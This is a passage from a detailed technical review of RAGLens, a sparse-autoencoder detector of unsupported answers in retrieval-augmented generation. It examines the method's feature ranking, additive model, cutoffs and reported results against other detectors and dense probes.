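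The theorem supports pooling across tokens rather than using only the last one, because with T = 1 the same feature would yield only 0.00018 bits. But it gives no reason to prefer the maximum to the mean. A feature's mean is zero if it is never active and positive if it is active anywhere, so the same argument works for mean pooling and produces the same leading term.

The proof also does not apply to pre-activation values. It relies on whether a feature is active at least once in an answer, but pre-activation values are almost never exactly zero, so this no longer distinguishes one answer from another. If the main results use pre-activation values, the case for max pooling rests on the comparison with the last token and on the idea that errors tend to be local.

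### Ranking features by mutual information

After pooling, each answer has about 131,000 values and one label. Xiong and colleagues estimate the mutual information between each feature and the label separately. They sort a feature's pooled values across the training answers and cut them at quantiles into 50 bins, so that each bin holds about 2% of the answers. The estimate is

Î = Σ p(b, ℓ) log₂ [ p(b, ℓ) / (p(b) p(ℓ)) ]

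summed over all bins b and both labels, with the observed shares of answers as the probabilities.

In an example with two bins, high and low, 50 of 100 answers are unsupported. A feature is high in 30 of the unsupported answers and 10 of the supported ones, so its score is h(0.4) − [h(0.6) + h(0.2)] / 2, or about 0.12 bits, where h is binary entropy. A feature that was high in half of each group would score zero.

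The ranking can also find features that a linear measure such as correlation would miss, for instance one whose middle values go with unsupported answers and whose low and high values go with supported ones. But it scores each feature alone, so if the SAE has split one concept over ten similar features, all ten may make the list. It also misses features that are informative only in combination.

*HalluSAE* (2026), a detector for hallucination in general, uses a different rule to select features. It combines an attribution score with a requirement that a feature's values differ markedly between hallucinated and factual samples.

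RAGLens keeps the 1,000 features with the most mutual information. To test the ranking, Xiong and colleagues reduced the number of features for Llama 2 7B from 1,024 to 1, keeping either the highest-ranked features or a random choice. Detection declined much more slowly when they kept the highest-ranked. However, both versions started from the same 1,024 features, which had apparently already passed the selection, so the experiment supports the order within that set more than the choice of the set.

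With logistic regression, using only the selected features instead of the full dictionary raised AUROC from 0.731 to 0.766 on summaries and from 0.834 to 0.847 on question answering, but lowered it from 0.840 to 0.801 on structured data. Xiong and colleagues describe the two as comparable. They could not run the same test with the GAM because fitting one on the full dictionary takes too much computation. Selection therefore makes the GAM practical and gives people fewer features to inspect, but it doesn't reliably make the detector more accurate.

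### High scores for useless features

With 50 bins, even a feature that has nothing to do with the label gets a positive score. A set of 2,515 training answers puts about 50 answers in each bin. If 64% of all the answers are unsupported, the share in any one bin will typically be off by about seven points through chance alone. The estimate counts every deviation as information, and deviations in opposite directions don't cancel. For N training answers, a standard approximation puts the average score of a useless feature at

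(50 − 1)(2 − 1) / (2N ln 2) = 49 / (2N ln 2) bits

Some useless features will score well above this average, and with 131,000 candidates the luckiest can look quite informative. The table shows what to expect if every feature is useless, independent of the others and spread over all 50 bins:

| Training answers | Average score | 1,000th-best score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,090 (all of RAGTruth) | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
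| 2,515 (one generator) | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| 839 (one generator, question answering) | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.090 |

The feature from the worked example has 0.034 bits of real information. That would probably be enough to put it on the list with 2,515 answers, but with 839, hundreds of useless features could score higher by chance.

If the average excess is the same for every feature, as it roughly is for pre-activation values, it doesn't change the ranking, and errors in the order come from chance differences between scores. Final sparse values also bias the ranking against rare features, because a feature that is zero in most answers occupies only a few bins and so gets less excess. For example, an uninformative feature that is active in 10% of answers occupies about six bins. With 2,515 answers, its expected score is 0.0014 bits, a tenth of the excess that a frequently active feature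 gets. A rare feature with 0.01 bits of real information would then tend to rank below a common feature with none, which is a problem for a method that is supposed to find features for rare and specific errors.

The feature ranking may fail entirely on Dolly, where each detector probably has only about 50 training answers. Fifty quantile bins would hold about one answer each, and a bin with a single answer predicts that answer's label perfectly. Nearly every feature with distinct values would therefore score close to the maximum, whatever it represents, making the order almost arbitrary. The detector could still work, but not because of the ranking, since even 1,000 arbitrary pre-activation values retain much of the information in a 4,096-number activation.

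Features selected by luck do not directly inflate the reported accuracy, because Xiong and colleagues select features on training data only, and such features will not help on new answers. Selecting features on all the data and splitting it afterwards would be a mistake, because chance patterns from the test answers would then leak into the detector. Luck does make the list harder to interpret, because a feature's presence among the 1,000 is weak evidence that it has anything to do with hallucination.

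A simple check is to shuffle the labels and rank the features again. Real features should score clearly higher than the features ranked with shuffled labels. Using only five bins would also help, because it reduces the average excess from 49 to 4 units of 1/(2N ln 2). Ranking the features separately on each half of the training data would show how many appear on both lists. Xiong and colleagues report none of these checks and no correction for small samples.

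### Fitting the additive model

The classifier is a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each selected feature its own curve, called a shape function, and adds up the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(z̃₁) + f₂(z̃₂) + … + f₁₀₀₀(z̃₁₀₀₀)

Here p is the estimated probability that the answer is unsupported, z̃ⱼ is the pooled value of the j-th selected feature, fⱼ is its shape function and β₀ is a constant. Suppose β₀ is −0.2. The date feature has a pooled value of 2.1 and contributes 1.1. A feature for wording copied from the source contributes −0.4, and the other features contribute 0.1 in total. Adding these contributions to β₀ gives 0.6, so p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 0.65.

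Xiong and colleagues fit the curves with the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a GAM from the InterpretML package. It divides each feature's values into at most 32 bins, separate from the 50 used in the ranking, so every curve is a series of flat steps. All the curves start flat. In each round, the software goes through the features one at a time and adjusts each curve slightly to reduce the remaining error. Fitting runs for up to 1,000 rounds, but can stop earlier if predictions stop improving on the 10% of training answers held back. The software repeats this process on different random subsets of the answers and averages the curves. It can also add terms for pairs of features, but the formula above has none, so reproducing it requires turning that option off.

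A thousand curves with up to 32 steps each have up to 32,000 adjustable numbers, far more than the 2,515 answers in one generator's training set. Small adjustments and early stopping keep the model from memorising the answers. On Dolly, the held-back 10% would be about five answers, too few to show reliably when to stop.

Logistic regression is a generalized additive model (GAM) in which every feature's curve is a straight line. With the same selected features, replacing logistic regression with a GAM that fits curves raised AUROC from 0.766 to 0.819 on summaries, from 0.847 to 0.884 on question answering and from 0.801 to 0.845 on structured data. Curves help when a feature matters only above a certain level, or stops adding risk once it is clearly active. On structured data, though, logistic regression reached 0.840 when it used all the features, so the GAM's gain there mostly makes up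 for the performance lost by selecting features.

Xiong and colleagues also tried a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Both can learn interactions between features, such as a date feature that signals an error only when a feature for copied wording is low. The GAM did better than both across the models and datasets they tested, and they conclude that the effects of SAE features are mostly additive. They may be right, but a few thousand answers with 1,000 features each may be too little data to learn interactions, and they don't describe how carefully they tuned the other two models. Detection was similar when they replaced SAE features with raw activations and kept many dimensions, so the ranking and the GAM may account for a good part of the performance.

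### Setting the cutoff

A working detector has to turn the GAM's probability into a decision. Xiong and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which requires a cutoff, but do not state how they chose theirs. The usual default is 0.5.

That default is not the best choice for balanced accuracy unless the training classes are equal. Let π be the share of unsupported answers in the training data. Balanced accuracy weights each unsupported answer by 1/π and each supported answer by 1/(1 − π). Flagging an answer is therefore worthwhile on average if

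p / π > (1 − p) / (1 − π)

which simplifies to p > π. About 64% of Llama 2 7B's training answers in RAGTruth are unsupported, so the cutoff should be about 0.64, provided the probabilities are accurate. An answer with a score of 0.58 is less likely to be unsupported than the average training answer, yet the default would flag it.

The cutoff should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed error is four times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag any answer whose probability of being unsupported is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. This again requires accurate probabilities, and they become inaccurate when the detector is used on answers with a different error rate from those it was trained on. Suppose a detector trained on Llama 2 7B's answers gives an answer a score of 0.60, but is used where only 14% of answers are unsupported, as with GPT-4 in RAGTruth. If nothing else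 has changed, the corrected probability is 0.12, which is below the cutoff. Without this correction, the detector would flag far too many answers.

Even a well-placed cutoff produces many false alarms when errors are rare. If 140 of 1,000 answers are unsupported, a detector that flags 80% of the unsupported answers and 20% of the supported ones will flag 112 unsupported answers and 172 supported ones. About 60% of its flags will be wrong.

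The safest way to choose a cutoff is to test several on labelled answers that were not used to rank the features or fit the model. The 10% that the EBM holds back is unsuitable because it was already used to decide when to stop fitting. Here too, all answers from the same source should stay on the same side of the split.

The held-out set also needs to be large enough. Setting aside a tenth of Llama 2 7B's training answers gives about 250, of which roughly 90 are supported. A cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of those supported answers might have a false-alarm rate anywhere from 4% to 16% in general.

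## Reported detection accuracy

Xiong and colleagues trained RAGLens separately on RAGTruth and Dolly and tested it on other answers from the same dataset. In these tests each reader model processed only its own answers. The table compares RAGLens's AUROC with that of ReDeEP, an earlier detector based on internal signals, and with the best of the other baselines:

| Model and dataset | RAGLens | ReDeEP | Best other baseline | RAGLens's lead over ReDeEP | Standard error of that lead |
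|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth | 0.841 | 0.746 | 0.729 (RAGAS) | 0.095 | 0.030 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.876 | 0.795 | 0.683 (perplexity) | 0.081 | 0.058 |
| Llama 2 13B, RAGTruth | 0.896 | 0.824 | 0.850 (ITI) | 0.072 | 0.025 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.721 (EigenScore) | 0.015 | 0.056 |

RAGAS prompts a language model to check the answer against the context. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigns to the answer's words, ITI applies linear probes to internal activations, and EigenScore measures how well several sampled answers agree. RAGLens has the highest AUROC in every row, but its lead over ReDeEP ranges from 0.015 to 0.095.

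### How ReDeEP works

*ReDeEP* assumes that a model answering from documents draws on two sources. Attention brings in information from the documents, and the feed-forward blocks add facts stored in the model's weights. *ReDeEP* measures each source separately.

For the passages, it looks at one attention head (one of the parallel units that do the attending) and one answer token at a time. It takes the 10% of context tokens that the head attends to most and averages their last-layer activations into a vector e. It then compares e with x, the answer token's own last-layer activation:

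context score = e · x / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

The score is high if the token resembles the part of the passage that the head attended to.

To measure the contribution of stored knowledge, ReDeEP converts the activations before and after each feed-forward block into next-word probabilities. It then compares the two sets using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of difference that is zero when the block leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, if a block lowers the probability of "1889" from 0.7 to 0.3 and raises that of "1899" from 0.2 to 0.6, the divergence is about 0.13 bits.

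ReDeEP averages both scores over the answer and combines them in a regression. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores on supported answers than on unsupported ones, while the later feed-forward blocks had higher knowledge scores on unsupported answers. The heads most strongly linked to hallucination tended to be those that copy text. Adding noise to these copying heads or amplifying the later feed-forward blocks changed the model's loss on supported answers more than doing the same to other components.

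ReDeEP's design makes it clearer why an answer might be unsupported, but it limits the detector to two kinds of signal, while RAGLens can choose any 1,000 of its SAE's features. ReDeEP also averages over the whole answer, whereas RAGLens uses max pooling. Either difference could explain RAGLens's lead, and Xiong and colleagues did not test them separately.

### Which leads are larger than chance

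The standard errors in the table are rough estimates from the Hanley–McNeil formula. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ unsupported and n₀ supported test answers,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). RAGTruth has 450 test answers per generator. With equal classes, this gives a standard error of 0.019 for RAGLens's 0.841 and 0.023 for ReDeEP's 0.746. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.019² + 0.023²), or 0.030.

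RAGLens's lead over ReDeEP on RAGTruth is about three standard errors for both models, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. With Llama 2 13B, though, ITI comes closest to RAGLens, trailing it by 0.046, which is slightly less than two standard errors.

On Dolly, which has only about 100 answers per generator, neither lead reaches two standard errors. Because both detectors were tested on the same answers, the comparison is somewhat more precise than those standard errors imply. If the two AUROC estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the lead with Llama 2 7B would be about two standard errors, but the lead of 0.015 with Llama 2 13B could still easily be due to chance.

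The drop from 0.081 to 0.015 on Dolly therefore doesn't need a special explanation. RAGLens may do worse there because it probably has only about 50 training answers, while ReDeEP has far less to fit, but that disadvantage should affect both models.

On RAGTruth, most baselines do much better on Llama 2 13B's answers than on Llama 2 7B's. ITI's AUROC rises from 0.671 to 0.850, and that of P(True), in which a model estimates how likely the answer is to be true, rises from 0.709 to 0.850. The 13B model's answers may be easier to classify. Flagging every description generated from structured data as a hallucination would give an AUROC of about 0.77 on them, but only about 0.7 on the 7B model's, so a detector that recognises the task would benefit more on the 13B model's answers.

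### What the accuracy figures measure

Xiong and colleagues also report accuracy at a cutoff:

| Model and dataset | RAGLens | ReDeEP | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth | 0.758 | 0.682 | 0.694 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.778 | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Llama 2 13B, RAGTruth | 0.833 | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly | 0.758 | 0.707 | 0.680 |

The reported figures are labeled balanced accuracy, but most look like plain accuracy. On Dolly, RAGLens's 0.7778 and 0.7576 equal 77/99 and 75/99 to four decimals, and ReDeEP's figures match 73/99 and 70/99. Balanced accuracy divides by the size of each class separately, so it would rarely produce such fractions.

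The F1 scores support this reading. F1 for unsupported answers is

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + errors)

The RAGLens paper describes its reported F1 of 0.8070 as the average over both classes, but that average cannot exceed accuracy. If RAGLens classified 77 of 99 answers correctly, its accuracy would be only 0.778. With 22 errors and 46 correct flags, F1 for the flagged class alone would be 92/114, or 0.8070, which matches the reported value.

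RAGLens seems to have classified four more Dolly answers correctly than ReDeEP did with Llama 2 7B, and five more with Llama 2 13B. On RAGTruth, it classified about 34 more of the 450 answers correctly with the smaller model and 20 more with the larger. Whether the reported accuracy is plain or balanced matters little for Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, because about half of the test answers are unsupported. It could matter more on Dolly, for which the paper does not give the class sizes.

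Accuracy also depends on the cutoff, and some baselines seem to have used poor cutoffs. ITI has an AUROC of 0.850 on Llama 2 13B's RAGTruth answers but an accuracy of 0.618. If the scores of supported and unsupported answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.77 at the best cutoff. RAGLens's accuracy of 0.758 with Llama 2 7B is about what its AUROC would allow. AUROC is therefore the fairer comparison here.

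### How fair the comparison is

RAGLens learns from about 2,500 labelled RAGTruth answers per generator, while many of the baselines, such as RAGAS and perplexity, need no labelled answers. RAGLens's higher accuracy than these baselines shows that the labels are useful, but not that SAE features are the best way to use them. Another baseline, ReDeEP, used RAGTruth's training labels to find the relevant heads and layers. The Llama 2 13B baseline was fine-tuned on RAGTruth's labels, so Dolly was an unfamiliar dataset for it, whereas RAGLens trained on half of Dolly.

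The fine-tuned baseline looks weak even on RAGTruth. Its F1 on Llama 2 7B's answers is 0.657, lower than the roughly 0.68 that flagging every answer would give. Mulakkayala and colleagues got much better results from the same family of models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B five times each and tested them on all 2,700 RAGTruth test answers. One run at each size failed, but the other four averaged an F1 of 0.788 for 13B and 0.748 for 7B. Flagging every answer in that test set would give only 0.52, because 35% of the answers are unsupported.

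Their best run caught 740 of 943 unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 176 of 1,757 supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.84. This isn't directly comparable with RAGLens's results, because the test covered all six generators and a detector can score higher by recognising which model wrote an answer. The result still suggests that a well-trained text classifier would have been a stronger baseline than the one in the table.

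Xiong and colleagues also don't test dedicated checkers such as LettuceDetect, which is trained on RAGTruth to mark unsupported tokens, or MiniCheck, which checks whether a document supports a claim, though they cite MiniCheck as related work. They do test FactCC, a 2020 checker for summaries, which did no better than guessing on RAGTruth. Their results show that RAGLens beats many methods that use prompts, uncertainty or internal signals, but not whether it beats a strong checker that uses only the text.

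Some of the baseline numbers also look unreliable. Four methods (SelfCheckGPT, LN-Entropy, energy and perplexity) have identical scores for Llama 2 7B and 13B on both datasets. Perplexity, for instance, should change when both the model and its answers change. LN-Entropy and energy also have the same scores as each other on Dolly, although they are different methods.

Xiong and colleagues don't state which baselines they ran themselves. The rounding suggests that some numbers came from elsewhere. ReDeEP's score of 73/99 is cut off at 0.7373, while RAGLens's 75/99 is rounded up to 0.7576. Copying published results is common and can be fair if the test answers and procedure are the same, but the repeated scores make errors likely in at least four of the baselines.

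### Why RAGLens has two sets of RAGTruth scores

In an experiment on transfer between datasets, Xiong and colleagues also report results for training and testing on the same dataset:

| Reader model | RAGTruth | AggreFact | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.881 | 0.833 | 0.785 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.867 | 0.829 | 0.788 |

The RAGTruth scores differ from those in the main comparison, where the 7B model scored 0.841 and the 13B model 0.896. The paper doesn't explain why, but the most likely reason is that this experiment used answers from all six generators, while the main comparison used only each reader model's own. AggreFact and TofuEval contain answers from other models, so a detector has to handle those anyway. Having both reader models process the same answers would also explain why their scores are so similar here. If so, the 13B model probably did better in the main comparison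 because its answers were easier to classify, and there is no sign that it is the better reader.

Pooling answers from different generators makes a high AUROC easier to reach. Based on Niu and colleagues' counts, a rule that used only the task and the generator would have an AUROC of about 0.84 on all of RAGTruth. RAGLens's AUROCs of 0.881 and 0.867 are not much higher.

The problem may be worse for descriptions from structured data, where RAGLens reached 0.845 with Llama 2 7B as the reader and 0.849 with Llama 2 13B. If those tests also pooled the generators, a rule based only on which model wrote the answer would do equally well, at about 0.85. For question answering, the same kind of rule would reach only about 0.73, compared with RAGLens's 0.884 and 0.877. RAGLens would then have found something beyond the generator's identity on questions, but its results on structured data would give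 little evidence of that. Reporting scores separately for each task and generator would show whether RAGLens detects more than the generator's identity.

The same experiment compares RAGLens with asking the reader model to reason step by step about whether an answer is faithful. On RAGTruth, this prompt had an AUROC of 0.484 for Llama 2 7B and 0.496 for 13B, no better than guessing. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models "know more than they tell". However, the comparison is partly between a trained classifier and an untrained prompt, and the prompt's wording may matter. Another prompt in their main comparison had an accuracy of 0.67 on the 7B model's answers and 0.73 on the 13B model's.

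### A rerun of RAGLens and a newer rival

*CORTEX*, from the Japanese telecoms laboratory KDDI Research, reports an independent test of RAGLens on RAGTruth's question-answering task with three newer reader models. The researchers used 900 test answers, 150 from each of the six generators.

The same study also tested its own detector, CORTEX, which processes each answer twice, with and without the retrieved passages. For each answer token, CORTEX subtracts one activation vector from the other to measure how much the passages changed the model's processing. A token may also draw on the passages indirectly, through earlier parts of the answer, so CORTEX computes a second vector that removes the changes in the earlier tokens that token attends to. A small neural network uses both vectors to score each token. CORTEX then smooths the scores, since unsupported tokens tend to come in runs, and uses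 the highest as the answer's score.

| Reader model | RAGLens, AUROC for answers | CORTEX, AUROC for answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.901 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.881 | 0.908 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.882 | 0.891 |

RAGLens's scores are close to the 0.884 and 0.877 that Xiong and colleagues report for question answering with their Llama 2 readers. This is good evidence that the results on this task don't depend on one team's code or one model family. It's not an exact replication, because the reader models differ and the paper doesn't name the SAEs it used. The paper also describes using the same neural network for methods that need a trained classifier, so it's unclear whether RAGLens kept its GAM.

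Neither RAGLens nor CORTEX is clearly better at judging whole answers. If about a fifth of the test answers are unsupported, each score has a standard error of about 0.016, so even the largest difference, 0.027 with Qwen3, could be due to chance. On HalluRAG, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, RAGLens did better with Llama and Mistral, and CORTEX did better with Qwen3.

CORTEX has a clearer advantage in finding the unsupported words. Its average precision, which is higher when the few unsupported tokens rank above the many supported ones, was 0.55 to 0.59 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.42 to 0.46 for RAGLens. Much of this gap came from smoothing, since RAGLens's average precision rose to between 0.51 and 0.53 when the researchers smoothed its token scores in the same way. They also had to adapt RAGLens for this test because Xiong and colleagues train it on whole answers.

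### Other detectors from 2026

Other recent results are harder to compare with those of RAGLens. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace each generated token back to the earlier tokens that contributed to it. They group tokens into fragments and build a graph of which fragments depend on which. A small language model then checks each fragment of the answer against its main sources, and the detector flags the answer if too many fragments fail.

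Hu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.766 on Llama 2 7B's answers and 0.818 on Llama 2 13B's. They do not report AUROC or include RAGLens in their main comparison. Their 989 answers per model match the question-answering part of RAGTruth in number and error rates. However, their F1 scores for EigenScore, 0.6682 and 0.6637, are identical to those in Xiong and colleagues' table, which covers 450 test answers across three tasks. Hu and colleagues say they took some results from an earlier paper, so at least one of the two comparisons probably uses a number from a different test set.

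It's also unclear which class the reported F1 refers to. The paper describes supported answers as the positive class, in which case labeling all of the 13B model's answers as supported would give an F1 of 0.75. But some of the baseline scores are possible only if unsupported answers are the positive class. Until this is resolved, a lead of a few points means little.

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, report an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama 3 8B on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Their detector measures the distance between the answer's activations and a representation of the retrieved text, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. They created the unsupported cases by replacing the evidence with contradictory text. These induced errors are probably easier to detect than RAGTruth's, so the result doesn't show that LatentAudit would beat RAGLens on RAGTruth.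 Averaging over the eight most distinctive answer tokens gave a higher AUROC than taking the maximum (0.942 against 0.912), so max pooling, which RAGLens uses, isn't always the better choice.

*HalluSAE*, from April 2026, uses SAE features but addresses hallucination in general. It first averages the SAE features of factual answers and measures how far each new answer lies from that average:

E = ‖z − μ‖²

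where z is the answer's list of feature values and μ is the average. It looks for the layers where this distance grows fastest for hallucinated answers, then selects 100 features there that push the model towards a wrong word and away from the right one. A logistic regression on these features makes the prediction. The paper claims the best results so far with Gemma 2 9B on HaluEval and TriviaQA. Its labels mark whether an answer is factual, not whether a passage supports it. The result is therefore evidence about detecting false statements with SAE features, not about RAG.

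### How often a flag would be right

Suppose a detector judges 76% of unsupported answers and 76% of supported answers correctly, which is about RAGLens's accuracy with Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth. If a share π of all answers is unsupported, the share of flags that are right is

0.76π / [0.76π + 0.24(1 − π)]

For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| | 40% unsupported | 5% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers flagged | 304 of 400 | 38 of 50 |
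| Supported answers flagged | 144 of 600 | 228 of 950 |
| Flags that are right | 68% | 14% |
| Passed answers that are supported | 83% | 98% |

If 40% of answers contained hallucinations, about two of every three flagged answers would have one. At a rate of 5%, which is close to GPT-4's on RAGTruth's questions, six of every seven flags would be false alarms, and passing the detector would raise the chance that an answer is supported only from 95% to 98%.

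Assume that 5% of answers are unsupported, and that a detector with an AUROC of 0.84 gives supported and unsupported answers scores that follow two bell curves of equal width. If the cutoff is strict enough that half of the flagged answers are in fact unsupported, the detector would catch only about 17% of all unsupported answers.

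## Whether the sparse autoencoder beats a simpler probe

Anyone who can run an SAE on a reader model also has the activations that go into it, and could train a dense probe on those activations with the same labels. The probe can be trained on any layer and doesn't require an SAE for that particular model. The SAE is therefore worth using only if it detects more errors or offers something that a dense probe lacks.

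### Raw activations in the RAGLens pipeline

Xiong and colleagues tested part of this question with Llama 2 7B. They replaced the SAE features with the coordinates of the raw activations, kept the ranking and the GAM, and varied how many dimensions the detector could use. The raw activations did about as well as the SAE features when the detector could use many dimensions, but their accuracy fell faster as that number was reduced, most clearly on AggreFact and TofuEval. They conclude that the SAE concentrates the signal in a small number of features, especially on datasets with a single kind of task.

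The tie with many dimensions is no surprise, because the SAE computes its features from the activations. At any one token, the features cannot contain more information about the label than the activation does. A linear classifier on pre-activation values is in fact a dense probe in disguise. The pre-activation value of feature k is

a_k = w_k · h + b_k

where w_k and b_k are that feature's encoder weights and constant. A classifier that gives each feature a weight c_k computes

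Σ c_k a_k = (Σ c_k w_k) · h + constant

This is a linear function of h, so a dense linear probe could learn it too. Any advantage of the SAE must therefore come from the sparsity step, pooling each feature over the answer, the GAM's curves, or directions that are easier to learn from with limited data.

The gap when only a few dimensions are kept is weaker evidence against dense probes than it seems. A concept's direction usually spreads over many coordinates, so keeping ten of 4,096 discards most of it. A dense probe instead learns one direction across all the coordinates and produces a single number per token. It would be fairer to compare ten SAE features with one or ten learned directions.

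Xiong and colleagues apparently also max-pooled the raw activations, which puts them at a further disadvantage. Suppose a model registers a contradiction by raising two coordinates at the same token. Take two answers of two tokens each:

| Answer | Activations | Largest value of each coordinate | Largest value along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 1.6 |
| Unsupported | (2, 2) and (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 2.8 |

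Pooling each coordinate separately makes the two answers identical, so no classifier could tell them apart, whereas pooling along the direction keeps them distinct. An SAE supplies such directions in advance, but a dense probe can learn one from the labels. If the raw activations matched the SAE features even with each coordinate pooled separately, a better pooling method might let them outperform the SAE features.

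RAGLens's main comparison includes dense probes, which do much worse. SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's probe, has an AUROC on RAGTruth of 0.711 with Llama 2 7B and 0.803 with 13B, 0.13 and 0.09 below RAGLens. Judging by the test with raw activations, much of that gap probably comes from the ranking and the GAM.

### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some resemble the RAG problem, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Others are quite different, such as guessing whether a headline ran on the front page. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, and the core results were similar with Llama 3.1 8B.

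For each task, they took the activation at the last token of the prompt and ran it through an SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines used the original dense activations and were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and a small neural network.

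For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data and then measured it on test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They didn't choose by test score because picking the best of many SAE probes that way would have favoured SAEs unfairly. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes lowered the average test AUROC slightly.

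They had expected SAEs to help more under harder conditions, where a basis of ready-made concepts might make up for poor data:

| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No gain on average |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No gain on average |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | No gain on average |
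| Shifted data | Eight tasks with translated prompts, altered names or harder examples | Often worse than dense logistic regression |

A detector with about 50 labelled answers, as on Dolly, can't therefore count on the SAE to make up for the lack of data.

One of the shifted tasks was to spot the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC dropped to 0.64 on French translations because it was not active on the French phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues tried removing features whose descriptions looked irrelevant to the task. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task that pairs questions with sentences, but it failed on a third task. The gains were small compared with the losses from the shift, so irrelevant features were not the main cause.

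A result on wrong labels is more favourable to SAEs. CoLA is a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. In a sample of 1,000, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Measured against the vote, a single SAE feature, a 128-feature SAE probe and a dense probe were about equally accurate. On the sentences whose original labels the vote rejected, the single feature did best and the dense probe clearly worst. Since the overall scores were similar, the single feature must have done relatively worse on the other sentences. Still, a classifier with one feature has little capacity to learn the annotators' habits. This could matter for RAGTruth, where which errors were missed seems to depend on their content and not on chance. RAGLens uses up to 1,000 curves, so it has much more capacity to learn such habits.

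The study did not directly test anything like RAGLens. Its SAE probes had at most 128 features in these experiments and used only logistic regression, although accuracy rose with the number of features on almost every task. With Gemma, it also used the same layer for all tasks, because the dense baselines did best there. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the study, called this choice of layer unfair. A model might represent a concept with a few features at one layer and many at another, and the wrong layer would hurt a probe with few features much more than a dense one.

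### Pooling the dense probe over tokens

An unsupported claim can appear anywhere in an answer, so the last token is a less natural place to look for one than for a property of a whole prompt. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE features, max-pooled over all tokens, slightly outperformed a dense probe at detecting prompts about biological weapons. But their dense probe used max-pooled raw activation coordinates, an approach that Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly.

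They built a stronger baseline, the attention-pooled probe, which learns where to look as well as what to look for. Its score is

s = Σ α_t (h_t · v), with α_t = exp(h_t · q) / Σ exp(h_r · q)

where both sums run over the tokens. The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what the probe measures there. Suppose an answer has 12 tokens, and h_t · q is 4 on a wrong date and 0 elsewhere. The date then gets a weight of 54.6 / 65.6, or 0.83. If h_t · v is 3 on the date and 0 elsewhere, the score is about 2.5, whereas plain averaging would give 0.25. For Llama 2 7B, the probe has about 8,200 adjustable numbers.

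Using a random sample of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues measured how often an SAE probe won:

| SAE probe | Dense probe | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of last-token and pooled | Better of last-token and attention-pooled | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent advantage from pooling SAE features came from comparing them with a probe that used only one token. However, the sample was small. The paper reports 60 datasets, but its three win rates match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% may reflect a change in only five datasets.

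The two lead authors, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, were more optimistic at first. They published a post on SAE probes with the subtitle "What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They later retitled it and added that an attention-based dense probe removed most of the SAE probes' advantage.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favourable to SAEs. Its classifiers used the full dictionary of SAE features, pooled over tokens, with each pooled value set to 1 if it was above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. They beat dense classifiers on safety-related datasets with Gemma models, but the dense classifiers used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same conversion to 0s and 1s in their own setup and got worse results. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole disagreement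 to pooling, because the two studies also differ in their features and classifiers. Gallifant and colleagues' result shows that a well-built SAE classifier can beat a last-token probe, and RAGLens's main comparison shows roughly the same thing.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE probes could detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, including prompts disguised with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round the model's refusals. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a probe with a few SAE features to handle this shift better than a dense probe, which has more freedom to pick up accidental patterns.

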